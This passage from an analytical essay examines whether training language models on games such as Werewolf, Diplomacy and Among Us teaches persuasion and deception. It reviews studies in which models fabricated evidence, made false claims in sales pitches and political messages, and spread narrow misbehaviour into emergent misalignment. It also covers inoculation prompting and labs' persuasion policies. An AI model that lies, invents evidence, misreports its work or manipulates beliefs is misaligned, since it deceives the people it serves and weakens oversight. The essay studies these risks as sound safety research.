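The researchers estimated that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. With the reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

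The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but many of the added claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, but 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

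A reward for changing people's minds therefore made a system more persuasive without using a game. However, the reward model only selected from replies that Llama had already produced, so Llama itself learned nothing new. The largest gain in the table is less conclusive, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, and the post-training could in principle have included games.

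These results are evidence against the idea that models need games to learn persuasion, but also against the idea that they would have become persuasive anyway. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. Developers' choices after initial training had a large effect, whether or not the developers intended it. Developers can reward persuasion through a negotiation game, or more directly by measuring changes in opinion.

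Diplomacy requires more than political persuasion, however. Unlike Diplomacy players, the participants had no plans to conceal and couldn't punish the model for misleading them. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If playing games teaches models social skills, models that practise games should improve at those skills more than similar models that don't, and the improvement should come after the practice. If games mainly reveal skills that models acquire in other ways, models should improve even at games their developers never targeted, and several companies' models should improve at around the same time.

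The public evidence fits the second prediction better. Patel published Clocktower Bench two months after GPT-6 Astra came out, so that benchmark can't have caused the model's large lead over Opus 4.6. The Hanabi results also fit this prediction better. But GPT-6 Astra may have trained on other games of deception, and outsiders can't compare models that trained on games with models that didn't unless developers disclose which ones did.

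Google's models could test whether publicity steers training. Google has promoted Werewolf since February 2026, so if publicity has this effect, its later models should do better at the game than their general ability would predict. Gemini 4 Carbon's third place on the Artificial Analysis index gives a rough baseline for that ability. Gemini 3's success doesn't count, because Google had already built that model when it added the game.

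Developers could provide better evidence with a few sentences in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already has a section on data and training. A useful disclosure would give the share of reinforcement learning that used games, when that training began and whether the model earned its reward by winning. Measuring persuasion in every new model would also help. Persuasion is not among the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI formally tracks in the card (biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement), so a steady rise in persuasiveness could go unreported.

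An experiment would be more convincing than disclosure. Researchers could give three copies of an open model the same amount of further training. They would reward one for playing negotiation games, train another on coding and office work, and reward the third for changing simulated people's minds. They would then give all three the same new bargaining test. Suppose the copies started at 40 points, and the one trained on games reached 55 while the one trained on coding and office work reached 52. The games would then account for only 3 of the 15 points gained. If the copy rewarded for persuasion also reached 55, the games would have had no advantage over rewarding persuasion directly.

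No such experiment can rerun the history of a research field, but researchers could look for a game's influence with the kind of count that Koch and colleagues made. They could count papers on deception before and after Game Arena added Werewolf, and compare the trend with that of a similar topic that gained no new benchmark. If only the deception papers jumped, that would suggest the game had drawn researchers to the topic, although Google might have chosen Werewolf because interest in deception was already rising.

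## Whether behaviour learned in games spreads to other tasks

Training a model on games could change how it behaves in other tasks, an effect researchers call transfer. Nobody outside the labs knows how much game training their main models receive. Skills and habits may not transfer equally well. A model that learns to weigh risks at poker may get better at mathematics, while one that learns to win by lying may become more willing to lie to the person it works for. Several teams have trained models on games and measured the effect on their reasoning, but the evidence that dishonesty spreads comes mostly from other kinds of training.

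### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues had language models play copies of themselves at tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game in which optimal play includes some bluffing) and a simple negotiation game. The only reward was the result of each game. Across eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%.

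Liu and colleagues think the models learned ways of reasoning that work in both games and mathematics. A poker player with the jack can work out what happens after folding and after calling, then compare the two. A student solving an equation can try n = 0, then n = 1. Late in training, this case-by-case approach appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

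The size of the gain depended on the model. The three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. Llama 3.1, which had been trained to follow them, gained 2.0, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Some of the improvement in the base models may therefore have come from learning to give usable answers. Results from a dice game that none of the models had practised support this explanation. Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 97.6% after practising only tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe can't have taught it much about dice, and the developer's own instruction-trained version also won 97.6%.

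The same caution applies to Truth and Deception, a game the model had not practised. Practice at negotiation raised its win rate from 49.6% to 82.8%, but practice at tic-tac-toe raised it to 79.9%, so the gain may not come from learning to deceive.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, suspected that much of what a model learns from a game is useless elsewhere, such as the fact that a king beats a queen. They had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game and changed the training signal to

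$$A = A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

where $A_{\text{game}}$ is how much better the result was than usual for that player's position, $\varphi$ scores how general the reasoning was from 0 to 1, and $\psi$ scores from −1 to 1 whether it developed over the game. If a model does 0.6 better than usual with a rule of thumb about kings, and its reasoning doesn't develop, both scores are zero and it learns nothing from the win. If it wins by comparing cases and its reasoning deepens, both scores are 1 and the signal is 0.8.

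With this change, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers out of 30. Stratagem's rerun of SPIRAL with its published code may be more useful. On another contest, AMC-23, the rerun scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. Stratagem's own method reached 60%, which beat the rerun but only about matched the original result. A developer couldn't count on a ten-point gain from this kind of training.

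In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 26 new zero-sum games. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's play, then let it learn by self-play. Its average score over 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play, so imitation accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points gained. When trained instead on an equal amount of the larger model's reasoning unrelated to games, the small model reached 60.8, which was 1.7 points lower than after imitating game play.

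*MARSHAL* (2025) reports that self-play on a mixture of cooperative and competitive games also helped models in systems where several models work together. Games therefore seem to be a reasonable source of practice, and they are easy to supply because a program can keep generating them. However, they appear to improve reasoning only slightly more than other practice material does.

### What models learn from games about lying

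Tic-tac-toe involves no persuasion, so it is a poor guide to what Werewolf or Among Us would teach. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on a text game modelled on Among Us, with four crewmates and one impostor. They taught crewmates to listen by having them predict the impostor after each message. They taught them to speak by rewarding each message with

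$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

where $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the real impostor. Suppose three crewmates put 20%, 30% and 40% on the right player before a message, and 50%, 50% and 60% after it. The total rises from 0.9 to 1.6, so the speaker earns 0.7. Impostors got the same reward with the sign reversed, which paid them for misleading people.

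The trained crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates rewarded only for the result and for finishing tasks. But Sarkar and colleagues found that they often made up evidence against the real impostor to convince the others. The reward formula could encourage this, because it rewards a speaker when the listeners reach the right conclusion, whether or not the evidence was true. Sarkar and colleagues call the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game, although they note that a model this small may have misremembered what it saw. They didn't test the model's honesty in other settings.

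Training a model on only the honest side of a deception game may not be safe. Villagers also have to persuade other players, and rewarding persuasion can teach either side to make things up.

A model may learn little if it is rewarded only for winning. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, researchers from Peking University, Alibaba and the University of Illinois Chicago gave a model 1 point if its side won and 0 otherwise. At Werewolf, its average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. A win has many causes besides one player's lie, so the model can learn little from the result about which statements to repeat.

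More specific rewards worked better. The researchers trained models as the Minion, a player who knows who the werewolf is and wins with it, and rewarded them when the others voted for an innocent player the Minion had chosen. All five models improved, by 2.1% to 28.7%. Rewarding models for both reading and influencing other players raised a team's win rate in six-player Werewolf from about 25% to nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning can make small models better at misdirecting a group, at least when the developer rewards misdirection itself.

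### Deception from rewards outside games

The closest evidence on habit comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which El and Zou trained models to compete for customers, votes and attention, though not in a game. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post from the same source material. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said what they thought and chose one. The model then learned from the version most of them preferred. In a second method, it also learned to predict their comments.

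The table shows the results of the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product or spread disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
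| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

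El and Zou's summary makes the effect sound larger than the table does. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and it leaves out Llama's fall on the same task. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Qwen also misrepresented products more often while barely improving its sales, so it isn't clear that buyers rewarded the false claims. Still, the models usually lied more after training, even though lying was not part of the reward.

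El and Zou measured deception in the same tasks the models had trained on, so their results can't show whether it spreads to others. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested new tasks in *Evolving Deception*. Their agents competed for contracts, reflected on each contest and then rewrote their own instructions. The models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same. One revision raised a Qwen model's win rate from 12% to 56% when the rules allowed deception. Ying and colleagues report that deceptive strategies worked well on unfamiliar contracts, while honest ones often failed.

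The contest's design made that result more likely. A simulated client chose the winner from the bidders' statements alone and never learned who had lied, so bidders faced no penalty for false promises. The models were also untruthful from the start, telling at least one falsehood in 84–94% of single-round bids even when the prompt didn't mention deception.

The strongest evidence that bad behaviour can spread from a narrow task comes from research on emergent misalignment. El and Zou recount that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples and found that the models became harmful or deceptive on unrelated subjects. In the standard example, a model that learns to write computer code with security holes may also give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming.

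*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) extends this to dishonesty, including lying under pressure, and reports that bad examples can cause it even when they make up as little as 1% of otherwise ordinary training data. The damage varies between questions, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which ones it would later answer badly. The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

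None of the experiments on emergent misalignment described here used games. The next table separates the studies by what their models practised.

| Study | What changed the model | Was it a game? | What the researchers then measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Self-play | Yes | Mathematics, reasoning and other games |
| Li and colleagues | Imitation, then self-play | Yes | Mathematics, reasoning and knowledge |
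| Sarkar and colleagues | Rewards for listening and speaking | Yes | Play in the same game |
| El and Zou | Learning from an audience's choices | No | Deception in the same task |
| Ying and colleagues | Rewritten instructions, with no change to the weights | A bidding contest | Deception and success, including on new contracts |
| Betley and colleagues | Imitation of unsafe examples | No | Behaviour on unrelated subjects |

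Some evidence suggests that honesty can carry over from other tasks to games. *Four Bridges* (2026) introduced a game in which every frontier model tested behaved deceptively, at rates from 6% to 100% and an average of 73%. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed on tasks where a model reports on itself, also reduced deception in this game. One of them adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B, and stronger adjustments produced less deception. If honesty carries over in this way, games may draw on the same dispositions as other tasks. That would make it more plausible that practice at lying in games could spread to other tasks, though *Four Bridges* did not show this.

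Comparing existing models tells us less. *Lies We Can See* reports 12 models' win rates as impostors alongside their scores on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict something it believes. GPT-5 did well on MASK but was only about average as an impostor. The paper draws no causal conclusion from 12 models.

### Why telling a model to lie might contain the lying

Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy for emergent misalignment and is directly relevant to games. A developer who has to train a model on flawed examples adds an instruction to produce the flaw. The model can then learn the bad behaviour as a response to that instruction rather than as its default. Most of the behaviour disappears when the developer later removes the instruction.

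In one of two 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, researchers trained a model on answers that were playful and brief, although they wanted it to learn only the playfulness. The model picked up both traits when the training prompts were neutral, but when the prompts asked for brief answers, it became almost as playful and hardly any briefer.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, shows how the protection can fail. The researchers trained a model on insecure code with an instruction that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved well under ordinary prompts, but telling it "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back. Telling it that it wrote insecure code also did this to some degree, and even an instruction to write secure code had some effect. The model had learned the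 behaviour and tied it to a broader set of cues than the original instruction.

A Werewolf prompt might accidentally work as an inoculation. It tells the model that it is the werewolf, a role in which all players expect lying. Because the role explains why lying is rewarded, training on the game may do little to make the model lie in other tasks.

This would make games that tell players to lie, such as Werewolf, less worrying than some that don't. Diplomacy's rules never tell a player to deceive anybody, so a model rewarded for a well-timed betrayal might learn that betrayal is how to succeed in negotiations. The crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues are more worrying still, because they invented evidence even though their role was an honest one. If lying spreads from games to other tasks, their lies seem more likely to spread than those of a player assigned to be a werewolf.

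A model trained to lie as a werewolf might also lie outside the game. An office assistant, for example, may also have confidential information, a rival and instructions to win a contract. If the model has learned to associate lying with secrets and opponents rather than with the word "werewolf", it could start lying there too. This is an inference from experiments on code and writing style, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of it on a model trained to play a liar.

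### Tricks that worked on models but not on people

A model may also learn tricks that work only on other models. The evidence comes from So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players form alliances to capture one another's chips, and nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. In January 2026, the developer of an online version had four models play the game and reported the results in *So Long Sucker*. None of the models had trained on the game for the project.

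Gemini 3 Flash did best in the longer games. It offered to hold other players' chips in what it called an alliance bank, promised to return them, and later announced that the bank had closed. The bank never appeared in 16 games between copies of Gemini. The copies took turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the games.

The developer then opened the game to the public. According to the later report, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, 605 people each finished a game against three models, and 535 of them (88.4%) won. If all four players had an equal chance, 25% would have won. Gemini had won 70% of the longest games against other models but won only 3.7% against people.

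The fall is less dramatic than it looks, because people won 88.4% of games, which left three models to share the remaining 11.6%, an average of 3.9% each. Gemini therefore did about as well as its rivals. The six models, mostly open or low-cost, were Kimi K2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and two of Google's Flash models, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. In 207 of the games, all three opponents were copies of Kimi. One visitor who tried the game reported that Kimi kept losing track of who held which chips and mentioned eliminations that hadn't happened, and a player can beat such an opponent without seeing through its lies.

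The developer explains this by saying that the models fought each other while the human waited. When a model captured a pile of chips, the victim was another model 86% of the time. But two of each model's three opponents at the start of a game are models, so choosing victims at random would give 67%.

Only about a tenth of the sessions ended in a finished game, and some players may have quit because they were losing. According to the report, the human had already been eliminated in just 0.7% of the abandoned games, but 98% of the players who quit did so before anybody was eliminated, when they could already have been losing. The project's own published results also contain inconsistencies. Its two sets of games add up to 751, not the stated 698, and the first report put Gemini's win rate in the longest games at 90%.

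The trial's main limitation is that it recorded who won but not what the players believed, and a person could fall for the alliance bank and still win. Models have influenced people in other studies. In El and Zou's study, people compared 925 pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. In the British experiments on political persuasion, models changed the opinions of thousands of adults. The So Long Sucker trial is therefore decent evidence that success against weak models doesn't predict success against people, but no evidence that people are hard to deceive.

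### An experiment on honesty at work

Researchers could test whether games teach a habit of lying by training identical copies of a model in different roles and then giving them all the same ordinary work. No published study seems to have done this. The copies would need equal amounts of training and similar opponents, as in the table.

| Copy | What it practises | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared liar | Werewolf, always as the werewolf | Tests whether lying spreads when the role calls for it |
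| Undeclared liar | The same game retold as an office dispute, with the same rewards and no mention of werewolves | Tests whether the role acts as an inoculation |
| Detector | Werewolf as a villager, with a reward for naming the werewolf correctly | Tests the effect of practising suspicion |
| Cooperative partner | Hanabi | Tests game practice without any rivals |
| Control | Mathematics and coding | Shows what any further training would do |

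The detector's reward should depend on its private guess, not on whether it persuades the others. Otherwise, it might learn to make up evidence, as the crewmates did.

The work would give the model chances to be dishonest without asking it to be. It might have to report on a program that still fails its tests, summarize a missing file, or describe a product whose specifications leave out something buyers want to know. The researchers would compare each report with a record of what happened. They would also need to tell lies from mistakes, for instance by asking the model separately whether the program had passed. If a copy answers that question correctly but claims success in its report, it has misled somebody, whereas a copy that gets both wrong may just be doing the task badly.

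Suppose the control and the declared liar each mislead their users in 2% of tasks, and the undeclared liar does so in 6%. That would be good evidence that lying spreads to other tasks and that the werewolf role prevents it from spreading. If both liars reached 6%, the role would offer no protection. If the rate also rose for the detector and the Hanabi player, the likely cause would be game training in general.

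Detecting a change in such small rates requires many tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,100 tasks for each copy. They should also repeat the training, because its effects vary. When the Peking University team trained the same model as a Minion four times, the improvement in steering votes ranged from 7.0% to 26.3%.

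A small lab could do this work. Feng and colleagues trained their model in about 30 hours on two graphics chips, though full games of Werewolf would take longer. Developers of larger models could then repeat the experiment, add their usual honesty training at the end, and check whether that training removes what the model learned from the game.

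## Whether misuse and alignment should count in choosing a game

Labs have to choose games before anyone has run such an experiment, so they can't yet know whether lying learned in a game spreads to ordinary work. They could still consider two kinds of risk. Misuse is when a person applies a skill from the game to something harmful, such as fraud. Misalignment is when the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by lying to the people it works for. Researchers have considered the uses of game-playing programs since 1950, but they made most of their decisions about misuse after choosing the game.

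### Decisions on record

Shannon opened his 1950 article on chess by listing eight machines that similar methods might make possible: machines to design electrical filters, design relay circuits, route telephone calls, do symbolic mathematics, translate languages, make strategic decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrate melodies and make logical deductions. He listed the military machine without comment. He gave four reasons for starting with chess: its moves and goal are precise, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, people think the game requires thought, and its separate moves suit a digital computer. The list of machines helped to justify spending time on a game, but none of the four reasons concerned whether a use would be good or bad.

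The poker researchers set limits on their work after they had finished it. In 2019 the Pluribus team planned to publish pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the program, but kept the program itself private. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, releasing it would probably have spread superhuman poker programs and disrupted online poker. This worry was reasonable because Pluribus needed so little computing power that the code was the main thing a cheat would have been missing.

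The team also promised not to apply the project's poker-specific code to defence. This restriction covered very little. Carnegie Mellon University said that Pluribus incorporated large parts of the technology Sandholm's laboratory had developed over 16 years, and his two companies held exclusive licences to that technology. One of them, Strategy Robot, applies it to defence and intelligence. Quartz cites a *Wired* report that Strategy Robot had a two-year, $10 million contract with the US Army.

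A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that "the defense component was front and center" during the earlier Libratus project, so the company wanted to make its own position clear. Sandholm had ended a talk about Libratus with a slide listing war gaming and tactical planning among its possible applications. But he also said that the new code could be used only for poker. If he was right, the company's promise ruled out an impossible use, while a military contractor kept the general methods. People also disagree about whether military planning is misuse, and the Army Research Office had helped to fund the laboratory.

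Meta was more open with Cicero, even though Cicero negotiates with people. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) announced the release of the code and the trained models, and Meta asked researchers to submit a proposal if they wanted the data. The licence on the model files forbids commercial use, which is unlikely to deter a fraudster, but the files are of little direct use for fraud because Cicero can only play Diplomacy. The methods may be more useful for fraud than the files. Meta suggested that similar technology could let an assistant hold a long conversation to teach somebody a skill, and a program that can do that might also be able to run a long scam.

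The main exception to the pattern is DARPA, which chose Diplomacy partly because its players betray one another. In October 2021, before Cicero played its league games, the agency invited proposals for a project called SHADE (Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers to use gaming concepts and artificial intelligence* (2021) reported that DARPA wanted AI techniques for negotiations that involve deception and collusion, and that it would award about $1 million in contracts. The results were meant to help build software that advises diplomats and weighs intelligence from sources of varying reliability. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) quotes DARPA's aim as improving key elements of diplomacy, "including strategic decision-making, collaboration, and deception". The wording does not make clear whether the agency wanted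 to deceive others or to avoid being deceived.

The people who worked on SHADE also described it in different ways. In *Game Night*, an article for the Texas Advanced Computing Center, Cunningham reports that seven teams spent 18 months on the project, which ended with a tournament between two people and five programs. Justin Drake, a researcher at the centre, said the goal was agents that could take part in diplomatic processes such as "negotiation, coercion, and alliance formation". Jordan Boyd-Graber, who led one of the teams, stressed countermeasures against online deception. DARPA did support some defensive research, since it helped to fund the study that counted Cicero's lies.

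Google is also a partial exception. When it added Werewolf to its public platform, Kelly wrote that this research was fundamental to building agents that protect people against "bad actors". In the same announcement, Kelly promoted Werewolf as a test of office skills, so it is hard to tell how much safety influenced the choice.

### Two papers with the same dilemma

Researchers who publish a test of deception have to decide what to release with it. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester to the game Werewolf, a player who wins only if the others vote to remove them. After each game, a language model wrote down what had worked, and the next Jester read these lessons before playing. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned, for example, to wait until the group had removed its main suspect, then vote against the consensus to look like a werewolf.

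Mittal warns that somebody could use the same loop to develop deceptive prompts outside the game, but still releases the loop, the prompts and the lessons so that others can inspect them. Mittal cautions against using them as "a deception scaffold", though nothing enforces this. The lessons are probably harmless, since a Jester wants to look guilty and a fraudster wants to look innocent.

The loop has more obvious uses elsewhere, but the evidence that it works is mixed. DeepSeek won 3 of its 10 games as the Jester without the loop and 7 of 10 with it, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's score fell slightly in the first run, but rose from 62.5% to 93.3% in a larger rerun with randomly assigned roles and about 30 games in each condition. Other researchers had published similar loops in 2023, so keeping this one private would have achieved little.

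*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on catching lies. Its game resembles Among Us, with one impostor (a Duck) and five crew members (Geese). Software extracts the factual claims players make in meetings, such as where they were or whom they saw, and checks each against a complete record of the game. A person reviewed 200 of these claims and found that the software had handled 199 correctly.

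Yuan and colleagues concede that their tool for measuring how easily players catch lies could help someone make lies harder to catch. They argue that the benefits outweigh this risk, and they released the tool under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. They say they deliberately framed the impostor's scores around how detectable its lies are.

Their results table doesn't fully support this. For the impostor, its arrows mark a higher rate of deception, subtler lies and less truthfulness as improvements. A developer who followed them would build a model that lies better. Yuan and colleagues could have avoided this by reporting those columns without arrows. Their approach is still more promising than a warning in the ethics section, because a benchmark's scores affect what later users try to improve and a warning probably doesn't.

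### What the labs' safety policies cover

A lab's policy on persuasion could affect its choice of games. If practice at Diplomacy made a model much more persuasive, the lab might have to test the model further or add safeguards before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed their policies on persuasion in opposite directions.

OpenAI included persuasion among the four risks it tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. It removed persuasion in April 2025, planning to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought the removal was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is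 a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon.

Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in a separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for every risk except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

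Deception does appear in the tiers for loss of control, which cover the risk of a model evading its overseers. The lowest tier includes a model that deceives in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios", a phrase that fairly describes most Werewolf tests.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of cybersecurity ability. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI judged that the model had reached that level. The company was still using the April 2025 version of the framework, which leaves out persuasion.

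Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The framework defines critical capability levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the new definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

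The company calls this level exploratory too, but it has a way to test for it. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or no AI. The researchers then measured the participants' attitudes again and observed their behaviour.

Studies like this and the British experiments on political persuasion weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release. A company also can't monitor what people do with a persuasive model that runs on their own computers. OpenAI is probably right that an influence campaign is easier to recognize from its accounts and messages than from a test score, but a company can both test and monitor.

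These policies are for assessing models and don't cover which games a lab uses. A model that became far more persuasive by playing Diplomacy would cross no formal threshold for persuasion under OpenAI's policy. It might cross one under Google DeepMind's, depending on how much it influenced people, regardless of how many games it won.

### The case for deciding early

A lab can change its mind most easily before it has built anything. After that, its options can narrow quickly, as they did in the poker project. Sandholm's companies had already licensed the general methods, so Facebook could restrict only the code it had helped to write. A lab that publishes a benchmark gives up most of its control over who trains on it.

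Deciding early, when the game is chosen, is also the only one of these measures that deals with alignment. The Pluribus team kept its program away from poker cheats by withholding the code. Withholding code would not help if a model had become dishonest through practice at betrayal, because the developer's own customers would still be using it.

Considering these risks doesn't require a lab to give up research on deception. Differential technology development, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a good lie detector takes two years to build and a much better liar takes one. If a lab starts both today, people will have to deal with the liar for a year without the detector. If it waits a year before starting on the liar, they arrive together. (The numbers are only illustrative, and the plan fails if somebody else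 builds the liar in the meantime.)

In games, this would mean training models to recognize lies in recorded Werewolf games before training any model to win as a werewolf. Yuan and colleagues suggest another defensive project, training players to make only claims grounded in what they saw and did.

The lab would still have to check that its defensive work was really defensive. Training on the honest side of a game led one model to invent evidence against the impostor. A lie detector can also help a liar, who could write ten versions of a false story and use one the detector misses. A lab might therefore publish its detector's results but restrict access to the detector.

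### The case against

Nobody is very good at predicting what research on a game will lead to. Sandholm's grant from the Army Research Office supported work on using game theory to steer biological evolution, which might help to defeat diseases or produce bacteria that clean up toxins. Few people reviewing a poker project would have foreseen that use, or what Brown considers the main lesson of poker, that programs do better when they have longer to think. A review based on foreseeable uses could therefore block valuable work and still miss the dangers.

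This objection is weaker for games that train a skill close to the harmful act, because the lab has less to forecast. Shannon's military machine was a distant guess, since a chess program would have needed much more work before it could advise a general. But a model that practises lying in conversation needs much less adaptation before it can lie to a customer.

Another objection is that somebody else will use the game anyway. Boyd-Graber defended SHADE partly on these grounds, saying, "If we're not doing it, other people will." Such work is cheap enough that one lab's refusal would prevent very little. DARPA's budget for SHADE was small by military standards, and Patel built Clocktower Bench for a fraction of it.

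But people could use this argument to excuse almost any research, and it works better for a small university group than for a famous lab. When Google puts a game on a public platform, it gives developers a ranking to compete for and an audience that will notice who wins. If Google had left Werewolf out, researchers would still have studied the game, but companies would have had less reason to tune their models to win it.

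The strongest objection to avoiding games of deception is that models' ability to deceive then goes unmeasured. Language models already mislead other players without any training on these games. Mittal argues that researchers can't measure or reduce deceptive behaviour until they have elicited it. A company also needs measurements before it can set thresholds, which may be partly why OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation.

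This is a good reason to test models on Werewolf, but not to reward them for winning. A lab can run the test privately and leave the results out of training. If it publishes a ranking, the risks depend on the scoring as well as the game.

### How the score picks the winner

In a hypothetical Werewolf benchmark, Model A wins 80% of its games as a werewolf, where it has to lie, and 40% as a villager, where it has to detect lies. Model B wins 60% in each role. The benchmark's designer can rank Model A first by giving more weight to werewolf games, or Model B first by giving more weight to villager games.

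| How the benchmark scores a model | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two roles | 60% | 60% | Tie |
| Detecting lies only | 40% | 60% | B |
| Lying only | 80% | 60% | A |
| All games, with two werewolves among eight players and random roles | 50% | 60% | B |

If $L$ is a model's win rate as a liar, $D$ its win rate as a detector and $w$ the weight on lying, its score is

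$$wL + (1-w)D$$

Model A's score is 0.4 + 0.4$w$, so it beats Model B whenever $w$ is more than 0.5. A designer can set this weight without meaning to. With two werewolves among eight players and random roles, each model is a werewolf in a quarter of its games, so $w$ is 0.25. If the designer instead had every model play both roles equally often, which seems fairer, $w$ would rise to 0.5, doubling the reward for lying.

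How a ranking weights lying and detection also affects what developers work on. If it averages the two scores, ten more points for lying raise the average as much as ten more for detection, so a developer who wants a higher rank will improve whichever is easier. A ranking that counted only detection would not reward better lying, but it would need every model to judge the same recorded games. Otherwise a model's detection score would fall whenever its opponents learned to lie better.

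Real models can differ in the same way. In QUACK, each of three models played 90 games as the crew and 90 as the impostor, against the same mixture of opponents. The last column shows how often the crew removed the impostor after a meeting in which the impostor told a provable lie. The averages are calculated from the published win rates.

| Model | Wins as crew | Wins as impostor | Average | Impostor removed after a provable lie |
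|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 27.8% | 54.4% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 32.2% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 13.3% | 43.9% | 58.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest average and Gemini does best as the impostor, though Gemini's lead there is small enough to be chance. Claude's poor record as an impostor is much clearer. Claude's crews won slightly more often than Gemini's but were far less likely to remove an impostor who had lied, which is possible because a crew can also win by finishing its tasks. Even a score based only on the crew's wins may therefore reward something other than catching liars, so a benchmark meant to encourage lie detection should measure it directly.

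### Five games compared

The table compares the main benchmark games by the skill needed to win, the people or programs that could misuse that skill, and what defenders could gain from it.

| Game | What winning demands | Who could misuse the skill | What defenders could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
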